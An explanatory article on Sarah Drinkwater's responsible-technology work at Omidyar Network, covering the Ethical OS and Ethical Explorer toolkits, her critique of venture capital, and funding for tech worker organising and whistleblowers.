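# Sarah Drinkwater on philanthropy, responsible technology and AI governance

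## Drinkwater's career and her view of what funders can do

Sarah Drinkwater is a British investor who began leading Omidyar Network's responsible technology work in 2018. eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up the philanthropic investment firm in 2004. Responsible technology is the aim of building and governing digital products so that they do not harm users, workers or society, and the movement that pursues this aim. It overlaps with AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that govern how people build and use AI. In essays, interviews and public events, Drinkwater argued that a funder could help change how the whole technology industry behaves, and that backing good companies one at a time would not be enough. Over a few years, she also changed her mind about who inside the industry would bring about that change.

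### Career

Drinkwater began as a features journalist, writing for the Guardian and Glamour among others, and then moved into community work, which in a technology company means recruiting and supporting the people who contribute to a product. According to the biography for her talk *Unlock New Resources*, she ran the British community of Qype, a European review site, and advised Nokia and Land Rover on social media. She later told Maddyness, a start-up news site, that she stayed at Qype until its sale to Yelp. At Google she started the Local Guides team, which encouraged people to add what they knew about places to Google Maps. Tepper (2020) reports in *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide* that she spent more than six years at Google, which means she joined around 2012.

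From 2014 to 2018, Drinkwater headed Campus London, Google's building for start-ups. *Sarah Drinkwater* (Lewin, 2019) describes a young start-up scene in which good people worked in separate groups and outsiders felt unwelcome. At Campus, Drinkwater ran a broad programme of events and built networks for parents, people of colour and female founders.

She joined Omidyar Network in 2018. CogX's *Sarah Drinkwater*, a conference biography, gives her first title as Director and Lead of the Tech and Society Solutions Lab. She was director of beneficial technology by July 2020 and was signing herself Director, Responsible Technology by January 2021. The last two titles overlapped, since London Tech Week's *Sarah Drinkwater* (2022) still listed her as Director, Beneficial Technology in June 2022. She left within the next eleven months, because Infoshare's *Sarah Drinkwater* (2023), a speaker page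 for a conference in May 2023, lists the Omidyar job as a past role. In June 2023 she discussed her newly announced venture fund, Common Magic, on Tech.eu's *Moving at angel speed without the traditional VC formality* (2023).

### A funder with two chequebooks

Omidyar Network combines a private foundation, which in the United States typically works by making grants to charities, with a limited liability company (LLC), which can buy shares in start-ups. The LLC can also give money to social welfare organisations, a legal category with more freedom to campaign than charities have. Omidyar Network's *How We Invest* calls the two arms "checkbooks" and reports totals since 2004 of more than $1.12 billion in grants and more than $739 million in for-profit investments. The split was roughly even in early 2019, according to *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019),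 so the balance has since shifted towards grants.

The Omidyars had created a conventional foundation after eBay went public in 1998 and found it limiting, because they wanted to invest in businesses with a social purpose as well as give money away. In 2018, the year Drinkwater arrived, Mike Kubzansky took over as managing partner and began the firm's first strategic review in ten years. Under the new strategy, the firm became much less enthusiastic about technology, which it had spent years promoting, and committed itself to "reimagine" capitalism. Both founders sit on the board. Kubzansky said Pierre Omidyar is involved in large questions such as the strategy review but not in day-to-day decisions on grants.

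Drinkwater's team could draw on both arms. It could invest in a young company and advise its founders, or fund a nonprofit to put pressure on the industry.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Drinkwater set out her starting point in *We shape our technology; then technology shapes us*, a July 2018 essay for the British think tank Doteveryone. She listed harms she thought technology was already causing, including shrinking attention spans and data that reflects people's worst biases back at them. But after years of working with founders and product teams, she did not believe that most products begin with bad intent.

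Drinkwater traced much of the trouble to how companies make money and who funds them, rather than to intent. She wrote that founders who want to grow large still end up with venture capital, which investors put into young companies for a share of ownership, counting on a few of them to grow very large. In her view, such founders need to choose their investors carefully and think hard about what they measure. She wanted the industry to move away from advertising and from monthly active users, the number of people who use a product in a given month.

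Two years later, in *Why we're investing in the rise of the responsible tech worker*, Drinkwater (2020) extended her argument from single companies to the whole market. She wrote that market incentives had "nudged us" towards technologies that do real harm to individuals, communities and democracies, whether or not people foresaw the effects. She also wrote that a handful of platforms had become so central to civic life that a private decision at Facebook or Twitter about what people may post affected free speech and the safety of Black Americans. That summer she told Tepper that scale and size caused many of the problems. The following January, in *Omidyar Network applauds tech employees who are demanding a voice through unionization*, Drinkwater and Tracy Williams (2021), who directed Omidyar Network's work on capitalism, argued that the economic power of large companies had spilled over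 into politics, and that stronger workers were an essential counterweight.

In Drinkwater's argument, funding leads to growth, growth to dominance, and dominance to unchecked power. This would hold even if everyone in the industry meant well, which makes it a better argument than a complaint about greedy founders. The step from funding to growth is the one to question, because she argued by example and did not compare companies with different kinds of funding. When Tepper asked which companies excited her, she picked small ones, such as the self-financing software firm Basecamp, and said it was really hard to think of a dominant company that had done a great job. That fits her theory, but it leaves open whether a company with less demanding investors would behave better once it was large.

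### Changing a "scene"

Funding one good company at a time will achieve little if the incentives of the whole market are at fault. Drinkwater told Lewin in March 2019 that beyond individual investments "we're working to change entire scenes", and she described two ways of doing it.

Drinkwater said funders can build tools and infrastructure, or help others build them. Her example was Ethical OS, a 2018 toolkit meant to help product teams foresee harm. She said funders can also build movements, by which she meant starting a narrative around a subject such as digital identity or financial inclusion so that people begin to treat it as a cause.

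The plan looks a lot like Campus London on a larger scale. Campus London also gave people who did not know one another a place to meet and a reason to come. But the London founders wanted someone to bring them together. A company that profits from the existing arrangement does not want this, and tools and conversation alone don't give anyone the means to make it change. Drinkwater's later writing addresses this problem more directly.

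### From executives to workers

In 2018 Drinkwater still had hopes for executives and investors. She wrote in the Doteveryone essay that responsible technology depended on ethical leadership, and she counted executives among the leaders, along with employees, policymakers and the media. She praised Marc Benioff of Salesforce for speaking of employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. She also admired the moral courage of the chief executive of Kairos, a facial recognition company, who had refused to sell to the government for fear that the technology would be used to reinforce racial bias. She hoped that a major venture capital fund would declare responsible growth a core goal.

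By June 2020 she expected much of the change to come from people who work in technology. In her essay that month, she listed what those workers needed, including education, practical tools, places to meet and "mechanisms to push back". The first three would have fitted the scheme she gave Lewin, but the last was new. She still discussed executives, but now as people whom others must hold accountable.

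In early 2021, Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams used *Our year in responsible tech* to draw four lessons from their work so far. Williams was a principal on the team and a co-founder of Zebras Unite, a group for founders who reject some of Silicon Valley's norms.

Their opening lesson was that the people the industry calls leaders will not take it where it needs to go. They argued that technology executives will not regulate themselves because "they have no incentive to do so" and answer to shareholders, who want the most profit. The two put their hope in workers, "from engineers to cafeteria staff", and in founders who were trying other business models. They thought a massive labour movement was in its early stages.

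The second lesson was that the industry had no common story about responsible technology. Drinkwater and Williams had found that "ethical tech" meant different things to different people, who therefore struggled to find each other and had nothing to rally around. The third, "We win together, or not at all", was a case for solidarity and slower, collective ways of working. The last was that acting with integrity can and should become ordinary business practice, because misconduct damages a company's reputation, attracts regulators and puts off people it wants to hire.

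The first and last of these are in tension, because executives have some incentive to behave well if misconduct can lose their company its reputation and its engineers. That incentive probably exists only when workers are willing to leave or protest and regulators are willing to act. If so, funders should support the people who can impose consequences for misconduct.

For the next stage, the two proposed combining "aspirational" work, in which people imagine together the technology they want, with "adversarial" work, in which they push back against what they don't want. They thought a movement needed both, since communities are defined as much by what they are not as by what they are. Their account of 2020 has examples of each. Omidyar Network had supported a project that held a festival on what healthy digital public spaces should look like, and had given the US Department of Justice, the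 Federal Trade Commission and dozens of state attorneys general a roadmap for antitrust cases against the largest technology companies.

Omidyar Network's *The Tech We Want*, the page for a series of public conversations that the pair hosted in 2021, explains what a funder could add. Many workers knew that their products did harm but did not know what to do about it. The protests of 2020 had brought attention and some gains, but these were easily lost because people lacked knowledge, planning and coordination. By March, the hosts were arguing in the slides for *The Tech Worker Labor Movement* (2021) that change "will not come from executives but from workers stepping into their power".

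It is hard to tell how much of this was Drinkwater's own change of mind. She wrote the 2021 essay with a colleague, at a firm that had become more critical of technology, just after several hundred Google employees had formed a union. But she had believed from the start that business models decide how companies behave, which gives little reason to expect much from a well-meaning chief executive. The 2021 conclusion follows from the 2018 essay more naturally than the praise of Benioff did.

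Her podcast interviews covered the same subjects. In his notes to *Sarah Drinkwater*, Clifford (2021) lists the trade-offs of scale and the role of talent in regulating Big Tech among the topics of their March conversation. Gall and Riggins write that she discussed how storytelling can make the industry more accountable, and what might replace large corporations and universities as the institutions that shape technology. The notes from co-matter mention online community organising and "micro movements".

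### Who holds the funder to account?

A funder that sets out to change an entire industry is exercising power without having been elected. The Stanford political scientist Rob Reich makes the general case in his book *Just Giving* and in an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Companies fail if nobody buys from them and politicians lose office if voters dislike them, but foundations have neither customers nor voters. Grantees see a foundation's mistakes firsthand but have little reason to speak up, because they hope for another grant. Taxpayers also bear part of the cost, because the state forgoes revenue on charitable gifts, which came to more than $50 billion in the United States in 2016.

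Reich names Pierre Omidyar as one of the donors who set up LLCs "at least partly in order to avoid the transparency requirements" that bind foundations. The Omidyars said they wanted to invest in businesses, and both motives could be true. *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, calls the charge of unaccountability overly formalistic and points out that public opinion constrains federal judges even though nobody can vote them out. Such informal pressure also reaches foundations, but it works poorly when outsiders cannot see what a funder is doing, so it matters that LLCs avoid the transparency requirements.

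Omidyar Network also invests for profit in the industry it wants to reform. Its *Responsible Tech* puts its investment in technology start-ups since 2004 at more than $750 million. An investor in start-ups gains when they grow, and may also gain when regulators restrain the large companies they compete with. This doesn't show that profit has influenced any grant. But Drinkwater argues that incentives shape what companies do whatever their founders intend, and if she is right, good intentions are no safeguard at an investment firm either. The firm's defence is that owning shares lets it influence companies from the inside. In the March 2021 slides, the hosts conceded that the firm had grown up in Silicon Valley alongside many of the companies whose dominance it was now challenging.

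Drinkwater answers the question of power in the early 2021 essay: "We aren't here to own, we're here to listen, empower, and contribute." She and Aniyia Williams admitted that they were still working out the firm's role, and said that it must find ways to hear the most marginalised people and respond to their needs. This promise about conduct doesn't resolve Reich's complaint about structure, because a funder can listen carefully and still decide alone whom to pay.

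A 2021 survey provides one check on the promise. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveys grantees for many funders, surveyed Omidyar Network's that February and March, and 98 of them, or 53 percent, responded. The survey covered the whole firm, not just Drinkwater's team. *Key Findings and Recommendations from Omidyar Network 2021 Grantee Perception Report* (2022) placed the firm in the top quarter of funders for openness to grantees' ideas about its strategy. In 2014 the firm had been among the funders that pressed grantees hardest to change their priorities, but by 2021 it was in the quarter that pressed them least. Grantees everywhere have reason to flatter their funders, but comparing funders should remove much of that effect. The worst result for the promise was that women rated the firm lower than men did on several measures, including whether it "recognizes and listens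 to expertise from grantees and the field with humility".

Reich still defends foundations on one ground, which he calls discovery. Because they answer to neither customers nor voters, they can pay for risky experiments that take decades to mature, and governments can adopt the ones that work. Omidyar Network meets half of this standard, because it takes risks but makes short grants. Its grantees associated it most with taking risks and supporting innovation. They rated it in the top third of funders for its effect on public policy, but in the bottom quarter for its overall impact on their fields. Its grants were larger than most and came with fewer restrictions, but their average length had fallen since 2014 and was now in the lowest tenth of all the funders surveyed. Such short grants fit awkwardly with a plan to change the culture of an industry, and the most common suggestion about the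 firm's grantmaking was to make them longer.

The complaint persisted after Drinkwater left Omidyar Network. The Tech We Want grew into an initiative under Aniyia Williams, and Omidyar Network put more than $8 million into it between 2021 and 2024, according to Intention 2 Impact's *Learning from the Process and Outcomes of Funding Collective Action*. It hired Intention 2 Impact to evaluate the initiative, and in their 2025 newsletter on responsible tech the evaluators advised funders to "think in decades, not grant cycles".

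## Ethics toolkits and alternatives to venture capital

Omidyar Network tried to change the industry's products with two free toolkits, Ethical OS and Ethical Explorer, which rely on someone inside a company to notice a possible harm and persuade colleagues to prevent it. It also supported founders who wanted to build companies without venture capital. Drinkwater thought the funding a company takes strongly influences how it behaves, which suggests that an employee using the toolkits may be able to do little.

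### Ethical OS

The Tech and Society Solutions Lab, then led by Paula Goldman, published Ethical OS (short for Ethical Operating System) in 2018 with the Institute for the Future, a forecasting nonprofit in Palo Alto. Omidyar Network announced it as a guide for product managers, engineers and other "makers of tech" who wanted to deal with problems before they happened.

The guide has three parts. Fourteen scenarios describe technologies that are already spreading and the trouble they might cause. A checklist of 21 questions helps a team look for harm in eight "risk zones", such as disinformation and surveillance. Seven strategies suggest what companies, investors and governments could do.

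According to the case study *Ethical OS Toolkit*, people who build technology concentrate on the problem they are solving and overlook the ones they might create. The toolkit's makers wanted teams to think ten years ahead, because Facebook took about that long to grow from one user to a billion, and to answer all 21 questions, even those that looked irrelevant. For example, a drone company has probably thought about privacy and weapons but may not have considered how a state could use drones once they are everywhere. One of the strategies was to pay outsiders, called "ethical bounty hunters", to find social risks in a product, as hackers are already paid for reporting security flaws.

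When the guide appeared, nearly 20 technology companies, start-ups and schools were testing it, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Techstars, which trains and funds start-ups. Cody Simms, a partner at Techstars, said the company wanted to help the more than 1,500 start-ups in its network get ahead of problems. The guide's premise, according to WIRED's *Silicon Valley Writes a Playbook to Help Avert Ethical Disasters*, was that companies can predict how people's relationship with technology will change and adjust their products to do less damage.

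Raina Kumra, the Lab's entrepreneur-in-residence, said in the announcement that "something as simple as a checklist can be a real game changer". The guide reached a wide audience. Her agency, Juggernaut, trained more than 200 companies to use the checklist, and the Institute for the Future taught more than 10,000 people through an online course. But these figures don't measure whether the training changed what companies sell.

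The Berkman Klein Center's *Industry efforts aren't about to disrupt tech's ethics problem* (2019) quotes early doubts from the writer Sara M. Watson, who saw Ethical OS as a sign of an industry trying to correct course but said "they just can't build the future alone". Treating ethics as a kind of forecasting helps with harms that nobody saw coming, but does much less when a company knows about a harm and makes money from it.

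### Ethical Explorer

Omidyar Network released the successor in July 2020, and this time Drinkwater introduced it herself. The kit contains a field guide, a card for each of eight risk zones, a blank card for any other risk, and stickers. *The Ethical Explorer Pack*, an account by Artefact, the firm that designed the kit, mentions five activities in the field guide, some for groups and some for people working alone.

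The table shows the old zones, as Coyote Communications (2018) listed them, alongside the new ones and the aims that the design magazine Cool Hunting reported for each card.

| Ethical OS (2018) | Ethical Explorer (2020) | Aim of the 2020 card |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, disinformation and propaganda | Disinformation | Truth |
| Addiction and the dopamine economy | Addiction | Healthier behaviour |
| Machine ethics and algorithmic biases | Algorithmic bias | Fairness |
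| Surveillance state | Surveillance | Privacy |
| Data control and monetisation | Data control | Transparency |
| Hateful and criminal actors | Bad actors | Civility |
| Economic and asset inequalities | Exclusion | Equity |
| Implicit trust and user understanding | Outsized power | Choice |

Most of the changes are to wording, but "outsized power" is new and matches Drinkwater's growing concern in 2020 with the dominance of a few platforms.

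The bigger change was in the intended reader. Ethical OS was already written for engineers as well as their bosses, but few engineers could set up a bounty programme or decide what their company invests in. In *Introducing the Ethical Explorer Pack*, Drinkwater (2020) started from the position of someone without that authority, writing that some workplaces do not welcome open conversation about product decisions and that leading one can be intimidating even in those that do. The field guide therefore includes advice on starting the conversation and winning support inside the organisation.

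She made the kit mainly for workers at start-ups and small and medium-sized companies, although testers told her it could work elsewhere. The choice makes sense if the aim is to reach people who can still influence a product, but it means the dominant companies that worried her most were not the kit's main audience.

In *Ethical Explorer* (2021), the software consultancy Thoughtworks placed the kit in its "Trial" category and noted that it drew on lessons from Ethical OS. Lena Shakurova, who runs two AI companies, based an AI ethics worksheet on Ethical Explorer and last updated it in February 2026. In the worksheet's final step, the team turns its answers into technical requirements and adds them to the product plan.

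### An illustration: a hiring screen

Suppose a start-up sells employers a program that reads CVs and passes the most promising applicants to a recruiter. The program learned from ten years of hiring decisions by one employer, which mostly hired men. The product, the team's questions and the figures are imaginary, but the structure of the exercise comes from the kit.

The guiding question on the algorithmic bias card is "How will we promote fairness?" Each card has three kinds of question, which help a team work out where it stands, anticipate risks and take the lead in making changes.

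To assess where it stands, the team might ask what data the program used. The program learned from managers' choices, which are not the same as how well people did the job. To assess risk, the team might ask who would lose out. Women would be an obvious group, and deleting applicants' sex from the data would not protect them, because career breaks and school names can reveal it. To take the lead, the team might offer rejected applicants a human review or invite an outside auditor.

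The team then tests the program on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it passes 300 men and 210 women. The women's pass rate is 70 percent of the men's. US guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below 80 percent, or four-fifths, as evidence of adverse impact.

But suppose that 400 of the men and 280 of the women could do the job well, and that the program passes 240 of those men and 168 of those women, or 60 percent of each group. The program then treats the two groups alike on a measure called equal opportunity, which compares only qualified applicants, even though it fails another test of fairness. If the employer's managers decided who was qualified, however, their old preferences may be hidden in the equal opportunity result.

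The card can bring a team to this point, but it doesn't show which measure to choose or what to do next. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in the industry and found that many who wanted to use fairness software did not understand the difference between such measures. In one study, some people tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. In another, many ran every available measure, then picked some and used them to argue that their model was fair. A hurried team could use the cards in the same superficial way and feel reassured.

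### The business case

If the team wants to fix the program but the client wants it next month, somebody has to persuade a manager to accept a delay. In her interview with Tepper, Drinkwater advised talking about the company's interests. She thought the risk of losing talented staff was a good place to start, since recruits, the board and the press would all ask about the company's values. She named Glitch and Buffer as software companies that people were desperate to work for because of their reputations. As a customer, she wanted to use Dumpling, a grocery delivery service, because it presented itself as treating its workers well.

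This advice is useful where the people at risk are also customers or potential recruits. In the hiring example, the customer is the employer, while the people at risk are applicants, who can't take their business elsewhere and may never learn why they were rejected. A lawsuit or a newspaper story might make them matter to the company, but then the worker's argument depends on pressure from courts or journalists.

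Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) also warn in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* that presenting ethical concerns as business risks can let business priorities determine which concerns count. This approach can help win support because companies already have budgets and procedures for managing risk. But an engineer who wins an argument for fairness by saying it is profitable has little basis for defending it when it is unprofitable.

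### Do ethics toolkits work?

Wong and colleagues read 27 AI ethics toolkits to see who their makers expected to do the work and how. The sample included neither Omidyar kit, but it did include similar tools, such as cards from the design firm IDEO and an exercise from Doteveryone, the think tank that had published Drinkwater's 2018 essay. Most of the toolkits gave technical tasks to individual engineers and data scientists. Many also recommended involving people whom a product might harm, but offered little help in doing it. Their makers commonly assumed that people who reflected on a problem or discussed it with their team could then change the product.

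Ethical Explorer is better than most toolkits in one respect, which is that its makers recognised that workers may meet resistance. But workers still have to persuade managers, who can say no. Only one toolkit in the sample, by the technology worker Kat Zhou, included resources for organising at work. Drinkwater was already moving in that direction, and her later funding for workers addressed the reliance on persuasion more directly than better cards could have.

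No published study appears to have measured the effect of either Omidyar kit on a product or a company. This gap is common. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications about 27 tools and found that most evaluations assessed whether a tool was easy to use. Only four publications directly discussed whether using a tool led to the change its makers wanted. Two of the four covered workshop guides, the kind of tool most like Ethical Explorer, but one study took place in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. A worker who finds an exercise easy in such a session may still fail to get a manager to make time for it.

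A later review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), still found a lack of empirically proven methods. Deng and colleagues collected 161 studies, up to August 2025, of which only two used controlled experiments and 106 used interviews. Interviews can show what workers think of a tool, but they are a poor way to find out whether the product would have been different without it.

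A fair test of the training would not be very hard to design. A funder could offer it to a group of companies, randomly choose which half gets it first, and compare what the two halves release over the following year. Juggernaut's work with more than 200 companies would have been a good opportunity to run such a test.

Researchers also disagree about how many people use toolkits. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) reports that people in the industry seldom do. Deng and colleagues found a clear rise since 2023, and many more workers now use tools that earlier interviewees had often never heard of. Both findings could be right if they concern different kinds of tools. Much of the growth is in software that tests models for bias and in documents that companies have adapted to their own procedures, neither of which is quite the same as a pack of discussion cards.

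Use has risen, but the obstacle that matters most here remains, as more than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies often give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. That fits Drinkwater's belief in the power of incentives better than Kumra's hopes for a checklist.

The kits still have value. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025), whose authors built one for companies subject to the EU's AI law, treats toolkits as support for difficult discussions and warns against making those discussions look simple. Drinkwater also set a modest measure of success, telling Tepper that she wanted engineers and product managers who had never thought about these issues to start asking questions. In the same answer, she called for clear regulation of the largest companies and for start-ups with different ambitions and forms of governance.

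### The argument about venture capital

Drinkwater had already written about those different ambitions in *We don't need another WeWork* (Drinkwater, 2019), an essay for the start-up news site Sifted. She used the failed stock market flotation of WeWork, an office rental company that investors had once valued at $47 billion, to question growth at all costs. She conceded that many things had gone wrong at WeWork, but thought the main problem was how expectations changed after the Japanese investor SoftBank and its Vision Fund put in $10 billion.

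Drinkwater's argument starts from the claim that venture capital needs companies to "go big or bust". A simplified example, which is not hers, shows why. A fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and wants to turn its $100 million into $300 million. Twelve companies fail, and seven return only the money invested in them, $35 million in total. The fund needs the other $265 million from the last company. If it owns a tenth of that company, the company must be worth $2.65 billion. Nobody knows at the start which company will succeed, so the investor has a reason to push all 20 to grow that large.

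Drinkwater linked growth to conduct through the example of Away, a luggage company whose chief executive had demanded that the customer service team cancel holidays to work harder. Some venture capitalists defended the chief executive on Twitter, and one of them argued that building a billion-dollar business takes speed and intensity. Drinkwater asked whether a luggage company needed to be worth a billion dollars.

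She concluded that many founders should look for funding other than venture capital or do without. Starting a company had become cheap, at least for those selling something simple to customers they understood, because they could build a shop from ready-made web services. A company that already had revenue would give up control for no good reason if it took venture capital. She made an exception for fields such as health and finance, where founders need a lot of capital.

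Drinkwater's arithmetic and her point about cheap start-ups are sound, but the middle step of her argument is weak. WeWork and Away show that bad conduct and venture money can go together, yet founders who already put growth above everything else are also the most likely to seek that money. She again argued by example, and these examples can't establish whether the money caused the conduct. Still, the investors who defended Away's chief executive are decent evidence for her side, because they openly approved of the behaviour.

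A harder problem is that, even if she is right, careful founders who turn down venture capital may lose to careless ones who accept it in markets where size is an advantage, because the careless ones can spend more on staff and advertising. Choosing slower growth protects a company's workers and customers but does little to restrain a dominant rival.

### Zebras and other routes

The main alternative in the essay was Zebras Unite, an international community of founders. Drinkwater disclosed that Omidyar Network funded it. The name was chosen in contrast to "unicorn", the industry's word for a private company worth at least $1 billion. The zebra's black and white stripes represent the founders' two aims, to make money and to do some good, without sacrificing either. They also favour cooperation and expect to set their own pace of growth. Drinkwater saw the group as part of a wider movement,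 often led by founders from minorities whom conventional investors overlook.

A community gives such founders company and a shared story, but they also need funding. Drinkwater listed crowdfunding, TinySeed (a remote programme for self-funded software founders), and Clearbanc and Earnest, two investors that take a share of earnings. She cited Basecamp as proof that a company could do well without venture capital. By the following summer she was also interested in cooperatives, and mentioned Savvy Cooperative, which had raised money from independent venture investors while keeping its cooperative structure.

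An investor who takes a share of a company's earnings can make money without the company becoming a unicorn, being sold or going public. Suppose an investor puts in $100,000 in exchange for a tenth of yearly profits, up to a total of $300,000. A company with yearly profits of $300,000 would pay that off in ten years, tripling the investor's money.

With returns capped at three times the investment, however, one success can't make up for a dozen failures, so the investor has to choose companies that will probably survive. Venture capitalists can back stranger and riskier ideas because a single winner may pay for everything else. Drinkwater's exception for health and finance partly allows for this. Her alternatives suit the many companies that can make a profit early, but they are not a replacement for venture capital across the whole industry.

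### Common Magic

Less than four years after the essay, Drinkwater announced her own venture fund, Common Magic. Her biography on Sifted describes her as its "solo GP", meaning that she runs it alone as the only general partner, and says that she invests in products "with community at their core". She has also been a scout for Atomico, a large European venture firm, finding young companies for it to back.

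This is more consistent with her essay than it looks. She opposed using one model for every company, but wrote that there were "great investors out there" who helped founders grow thoughtfully. She also thought that founders who rejected venture capital would improve it, because the best funds would have to compete on their sense of purpose. An investor who believed this could reasonably try to run such a fund.

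The size of the fund matters more than its purpose. If the imaginary fund above were a tenth as large and owned the same share of each company, its one big winner would need to be worth $265 million instead of $2.65 billion. A small fund can therefore do well from companies that would be too small to produce the returns a giant fund needs. But it still needs a winner, and still has reason to prefer a founder who wants to grow quickly over one content with a steady profit.

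The argument is weaker for later rounds of funding. A company that starts with a small cheque and grows will often turn to larger funds for the next one, and those funds will have their own expectations about returns and probably more votes. A single investor with a small stake has little power to stop them. The pressure to grow may be strong for products built around a community, since many become more useful as more people join, but growing too fast can spoil the community that made them worth joining.

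The title of her Tech.eu conversation about the fund highlighted speed and informality. Both help founders, but they don't change what a fund later needs from a company. Terms that let a founder buy back the fund's shares out of profits and stay small would fit her 2019 argument better.

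## Funding for tech workers and whistleblowers

A toolkit offers little further help to an employee who finds a flaw in a product but can't persuade a manager to fix it. In her June 2020 essay, Drinkwater listed five kinds of support that tech workers need: accessible education, practical tools, mechanisms to push back, new models and narratives to look up to, and spaces where like-minded people can meet. Omidyar Network had funded such work since 2018, and she gave an example of each kind of support.

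### Courses, ideas and a professional association

Her example of education was the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a competition for universities that want to teach ethics within computing degrees. Omidyar Network started it in October 2018 with Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. In the first stage, the four funders gave 17 American programmes $2.47 million, or about $145,000 each. Much of this paid for changes to ordinary technical classes. At Georgia Tech, students role-play to work out how facial recognition or self-driving cars might affect a community. At the University of Utah, students learning how bitcoin mining algorithms work also study how much energy the algorithms use.

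The funders had awarded $3.5 million by 2021, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge*. The programme then expanded to Kenya and India, and the Mozilla and Mellon foundations are jointly supporting a new American round in 2026. Others have kept the work going, which is a good result for a funder known for short grants. But the programme reaches people before they have a job, and so before they could have a dispute with an employer.

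The practical tools were Omidyar Network's Ethical OS and, later, Ethical Explorer. As a new model, Drinkwater named "time well spent", which Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology had proposed as a measure of a product's success. It would correct a fault in the monthly active users metric, which she had criticised in 2018, because an app can score well on that metric even if people open it every day and regret it.

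Her example of a shared space was the Trust and Safety Professional Association, then Omidyar Network's newest grantee. "Trust and safety" is the industry's name for work that ranges from catching financial fraud to deciding which posts to remove. The association is for people who do this work, including contractors, and aims to develop common standards. Facebook, Google and Twitter backed it, and Omidyar Network designed its grant to draw in smaller companies as well. Only individuals can become members, a rule Drinkwater considered crucial to the association's independence. Even so, because the largest platforms support it, the association is better placed to agree standards with them than to organise their workers against them.

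Logic School, which Drinkwater and Williams added to the list in early 2021, is closer to organising. They described it as a place for tech workers to learn about "creative protest". It has since become Collective Action School and admits software engineers, warehouse workers and drivers. Its 2023 course took about five hours a week for 13 weeks, according to the school's *Remake tech from below*. Each student worked towards a project, such as organising a workplace or building a platform that its workers own.

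The school ran again in 2026, with groups in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Collective Action School's *Remaking tech from below* still credits Omidyar Network's The Tech We Want programme with making the school free. It also warns that the school may not suit people already active in a union, so the school mostly brings in beginners.

### Coworker and the Solidarity Fund

Drinkwater gave Coworker, a nonprofit that trains and coaches people who want to organise at work, as an example of a way to push back. In 2019 a group of tech workers who had seen or suffered retaliation asked Coworker to create a fund they could use to support one another. Vanian (2022) reports in *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal* that the engineer Liz Fong-Jones started the fund with $100,000 from stock options she cashed in when she left Google. Omidyar Network gave $350,000,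 which helped cover the start-up costs.

The Solidarity Fund opened in December 2020 and ran out of money in less than two weeks, according to Shareable's *The Solidarity Fund is helping labor organizers take on Big Tech*. Its first round paid $2,500 each to 50 people. By January 2022 it had paid a total of $140,000 to 56 people, well under half of what Omidyar Network had contributed to start the fund.

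One of them was Jordan Flowers, an Amazon warehouse worker in New York who has lupus. He had joined a walkout over safety early in the pandemic and says Amazon fired him for it. Amazon soon took him back and called the dismissal an accident. Flowers told Vanian that the money let him travel to more rallies while he dealt with his health and his bills.

Coworker Solidarity Fund reports in *Worker Funds* that it has supported more than 300 workers, including Starbucks staff. The page lists all of its funds as due to "reopen soon". The fund for tech workers takes applications again whenever donations cover at least five stipends, which is only $12,500. So Omidyar Network's money seems to have paid for a working institution without giving it a steady income.

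The fund partly addresses Reich's complaint that foundations decide alone whom to pay, because a committee of tech workers reviews applications with the fund's staff. However, Omidyar Network had a connection to the fund, since Coworker Solidarity Fund has listed Eshanthi Ranasinghe, a principal at the firm, as its board treasurer.

Applicants to the tech fund must be acting with colleagues to improve working conditions in the industry. The fund can help with some legal fees, including those of a whistleblower who sues after being dismissed. But an engineer who acts alone to warn the public about a dangerous product may not qualify.

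### The Tech Worker Handbook

Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams hosted two Tech We Want conversations in 2021. The first, on 9 February, was about whistleblowers, and the second, on 16 March, was about the labour movement in technology. The four speakers at the second included Fong-Jones and Ben Tarnoff, a founder of the magazine behind Logic School, so the firm was partly giving a platform to people it already funded.

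The February speaker was Ifeoma Ozoma, who had worked on public policy at Google, Facebook and Pinterest. She left Pinterest in 2020 and went public about racism, sexism and unequal pay there. She then founded a consultancy, Earthseed, and joined Drinkwater's team as an adviser on strengthening tech workers' ability to blow the whistle.

*Tech Whistleblowing* (2021), Omidyar Network's slides for the event, describes a tech whistleblower as any worker in the industry, technical or not, who exposes the abuse of employees or harm to people outside the company. The main legal danger is civil, because an employer is more likely to enforce a worker's nondisclosure agreement (a contract to keep certain things secret) than to seek a prosecution.

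Ozoma planned to offer free guides to the law, the press, and digital and physical security, along with whistleblowers' own stories. The guides would cover practical questions, such as what to do if your only computer belongs to the company. She wanted unions and informal groups of workers to share them openly, so that having a copy would not mark anyone as a whistleblower. She also planned to help people who had lost their jobs because of whistleblowing pay for therapy, support groups and health insurance, which many Americans get through an employer.

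The guides came out in October 2021 as the Tech Worker Handbook. Ozoma created it with funding from Omidyar Network, according to both The Tech Worker Handbook's *Contributors* and Axios' *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers*. Frances Haugen had just revealed herself as the source of a large leak of Facebook's internal research, but Ozoma told Hendrix (2021), in *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths*, that she had been working on the Handbook for more than a year.

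Specialists wrote its four guides:

- **Legal:** The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, spent months interviewing lawyers and people who had spoken out, including Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung of the failed blood-testing company Theranos. It describes the work in The Signals Network's *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook*.
- **Media:** Lioness, which helps workers tell their stories publicly, explains matters such as what it means to speak to a reporter "on background".
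- **Security:** The researcher Matt Mitchell and the consultancy Elite Strategy Global cover company monitoring software, and what to do if an employer sends private investigators.
- **Stories:** The Whistleblowing International Network helps tech workers give their own accounts.

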